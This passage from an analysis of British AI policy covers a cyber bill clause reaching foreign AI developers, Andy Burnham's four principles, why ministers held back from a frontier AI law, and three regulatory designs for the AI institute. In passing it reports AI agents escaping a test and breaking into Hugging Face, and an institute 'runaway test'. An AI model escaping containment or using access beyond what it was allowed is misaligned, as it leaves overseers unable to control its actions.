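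Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause much more broadly. In her account, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

The two descriptions are compatible. A clause can grant wide powers that ministers intend to use narrowly, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. Suppose a grid operator buys access to an American model to help balance electricity supply. The developer sells directly to an essential service, and a failure could cause blackouts, so the original definition might well cover the developer. If the operator's staff use the model only to draft emails, a regulator would struggle to call the developer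 critical. If the operator instead downloads a Chinese developer's open-weight model for free, that developer has sold it nothing. Smith thinks the bill could reach open-weight developers as well, which would seem to require a broader definition than the one ministers started with.

The penalties could be large enough to matter to a foreign company. The bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, whichever was higher. If the same ceiling applies under the new clause, the maximum percentage would be higher than the 3% in the EU's AI Act. But it would still be hard to collect a fine from a company with no British assets.

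Even on Smith's reading, the clause may give the government power over a developer only once a hospital or power company depends on its model. A model still in the laboratory has no customers, so the clause would probably not have covered OpenAI's agents when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the clause would have covered Mythos 5.1. Reynolds could therefore support this bill and still oppose compulsory testing before release.

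Smith complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to debate it. Her complaint was fair, because the government had spent more than two years explaining why a law on AI developers needed careful thought, and was now taking possibly wide powers over them through a late addition to a bill about something else.

The institute played a small part in this. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office mentioned the institute's evaluations of new models as parallel work, but cited none of the institute's findings as the reason for the amendment. It also asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to examine how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. That work is useful preparation for rules, but the incidents themselves seem to have influenced ministers more. One of them was the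 institute's own runaway test, so the institute may have strengthened the case for a law partly by accident.

### The four principles

The institute's influence was much clearer on 30 November, when Burnham cited its letter in telling MPs why he was acting. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". He said that people in the AI laboratories had told him intervention was needed, and that even they were worried about how fast things were moving.

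His four principles were control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Twelve days earlier, the Commons business committee had identified ten gaps, several of which concern the same issues.

Control is the hardest of the four to turn into law because nobody could yet certify that a developer had achieved it. The institute's work therefore makes a law look more urgent, but it also shows that a law could guarantee little.

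As part of the principle of AI for good, Burnham wanted developers to concentrate models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones. Applied strictly, this demand would rule out releasing the most capable models as open weights, since developers cannot choose who downloads them. Burnham did not say whether he intended to rule out such releases.

He announced no bill to enforce any of this against developers. The Prime Minister's Office listed a new Cabinet AI committee chaired by Burnham, a promise to pass the cyber bill, and £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services. The institute's help with independent evaluation was optional for companies. The institute had given the Prime Minister a reason to act, and at home he mostly spent more on the kinds of work Britain was already doing.

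### Other explanations for the missing law

American politics explains the retreat of 2025 better than the institute does. SCL reported the promise of binding rules on 17 January, three days before Donald Trump returned to the White House. In February Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The Guardian reported that month that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new administration. Neither Clark nor Lloyd gave this reason later in the year, but ministers who wanted good relations with Washington were unlikely to give it in Parliament.

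Growth policy is the reason Clark came closest to giving. It can't explain the change by itself, because the government's response to the Action Plan had also promised the statutory footing. In January ministers evidently thought they could pursue growth and regulate a few companies at the same time. They may later have become more afraid of losing American investment and models, which would make both growth policy and American pressure part of the explanation.

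The fear has some basis. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so other causes must explain its 7%. Going by the difference between Britain and the EU, the AI Act affected at most about one release in 25, and probably fewer, because Europe has other technology rules.

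Changes of government mattered more in 2026 than when the retreat began. Labour's arrival in 2024 had produced the promise of a bill, and the retreat began under the same party, prime minister and technology secretary. Burnham's arrival then interrupted whatever work remained. Just before Burnham took over, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him or his team. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Burnham to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a harsher international climate. Within days of taking over, he also broke up the science department, which had been responsible for the bill.

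Parliament is slow even when ministers want a law. The cyber bill had not become an Act more than a year after its introduction, and it had far fewer powerful opponents than a frontier AI bill would have.

The institute probably added a little to the delay. It made the voluntary system look better, and Narayan and Lloyd both used its work when defending the absence of legal powers. But there is no good evidence that ministers would have legislated without the institute. They had declined to do so before it was founded, and in 2025 they had stronger reasons to hesitate.

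The case that the institute prepared the ground for a law is stronger, but the February 2024 conditions for legislating show the limits of that case. By November 2026 the institute had supplied strong evidence that safeguards were inadequate. A major developer had withheld a model from it, and several companies had not published the safety policies they promised in Seoul. The Commons committee had found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and had suggested targeted remedies. A Conservative minister applying the conditions honestly would have struggled to explain why they were not met. Ministers now gave other reasons for not legislating, such as access to models and the limits of British jurisdiction. More research can do little to address those reasons, so the institute could go on learning indefinitely without bringing a law closer.

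### Three ways to combine expertise with enforcement

If Parliament does legislate, it will have to decide what happens to the institute. Three designs would combine its expertise with binding rules.

| Design | The institute's role | Who could penalise a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bill, proposed by the Tony Blair Institute | Research, standards and technical advice | Possibly ministers at first, and a new regulator later |
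| Separate regulator | Testing and research, mostly by agreement | The regulator |
| The institute as regulator, proposed by ControlAI | Licensing, inspection and enforcement | The institute |

The Tony Blair Institute wrote its 2024 paper with people from industry, universities and civil society. The paper proposes a bill that would give well-funded developers binding duties to manage and report risks. Government scientists would develop the standards for judging whether developers had met those duties, but private assurance firms might carry out many of the routine checks. The paper compares the scientists' role to that of the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards but does not enforce them. Council trading standards officers can instead prosecute a shop owner whose scales are wrong.

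This design would best preserve companies' trust. It would also protect the institute from ministers, because an Act would guarantee its independence. The paper warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent, never did, and was less effective as a result. Later events support the warning. Ministers have renamed the AI institute, told it not to focus on bias and moved it between departments, all without a vote in Parliament.

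The design is weaker on access. The bill would delegate decisions about model access to other authorities, and the paper leaves open whether a regulator should exist from the start. If ministers held the powers in the meantime, they could be slow to penalise a developer because they hope to attract investment. Waiting was reasonable in 2024, when the authors judged that frontier systems posed only limited cyber, biological and security risks. That is no longer a safe assumption. Ritchie notes that Mythos has since found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities.

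The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory powers over developers and also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that the institute's work relies on. A separate regulator is the most natural way to get both. The institute's scientists could keep helping companies repair their safeguards, while officials elsewhere issued orders and fines.

The hard part is deciding what the scientists may tell the regulator. If they pass on everything, companies will be as guarded with them as with any regulator. But a regulator that receives nothing from them will need its own testers, and few people can do the work. Parliament could keep most of what companies volunteer confidential and require the scientists to report only a serious and immediate danger. Companies would still argue about which dangers qualified, but they would know in advance that the scientists had to report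 some of them.

A new regulator could also make poor coordination worse. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. The cyber bill relies on about a dozen regulators for different sectors. Several of them might examine the same frontier model and ask the institute for help.

ControlAI would avoid this by making the institute the regulator. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would also need a licence. So would companies that build applications on a licensed model, although approval would be automatic if they did not add significant capabilities. A security board could order the institute's licensees to shut a model down.

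The data centre threshold is low. One advanced AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a centre with about a hundred of them would need a licence. That centre would take around three years to train a model at the 10^25 threshold. The rule would therefore cover many universities and businesses that could not realistically train such a model. ControlAI would also ban the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems, which could require the leading companies to change their current methods at once. ControlAI would regard that as the point of the rule, but the plan goes far beyond a duty to share models for testing.

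This design could give the institute the strongest access, since a developer that refused could lose its licence. It would also do the most damage to the trust the institute has earned. The government has already promised, as ControlAI says, to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one, but ministers meant to strengthen voluntary collaboration and never mentioned licences.

One body can both research hazards and enforce the law. Britain's Health and Safety Executive runs its own research laboratory and prosecutes employers who break workplace safety law. But licensing creates a conflict of interest that ordinary inspection does not. Scientists who have approved a model may be slow to find that it was dangerous all along, because that would reveal their own mistake.

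A right to inspect can be separated from a power to punish, and none of these plans makes enough use of that. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is separate from the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates the airlines, but it has legal powers of its own. Its inspectors can enter a site and take the flight recorders, and obstructing them is an offence. They do not assign blame or fine anyone. The AI institute could have a similar right to examine frontier models, and a court or regulator could penalise developers that refuse.

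Companies would cooperate less willingly than they do now, but they would still get free help with their safeguards, and the scientists' findings would not lead directly to a fine. The comparison with air accident inspectors has one weakness, which is that they usually arrive after a crash, when delay does the airline little harm. The institute would need a model before launch, so Parliament would have to limit how long it could keep a developer waiting.

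A right like that should come with more duties to Parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting the committee had requested. An Act could require the institute to give evidence to MPs and publish how often it has used its powers. The Act should also make another body responsible for investigating when the institute's own tests go wrong.
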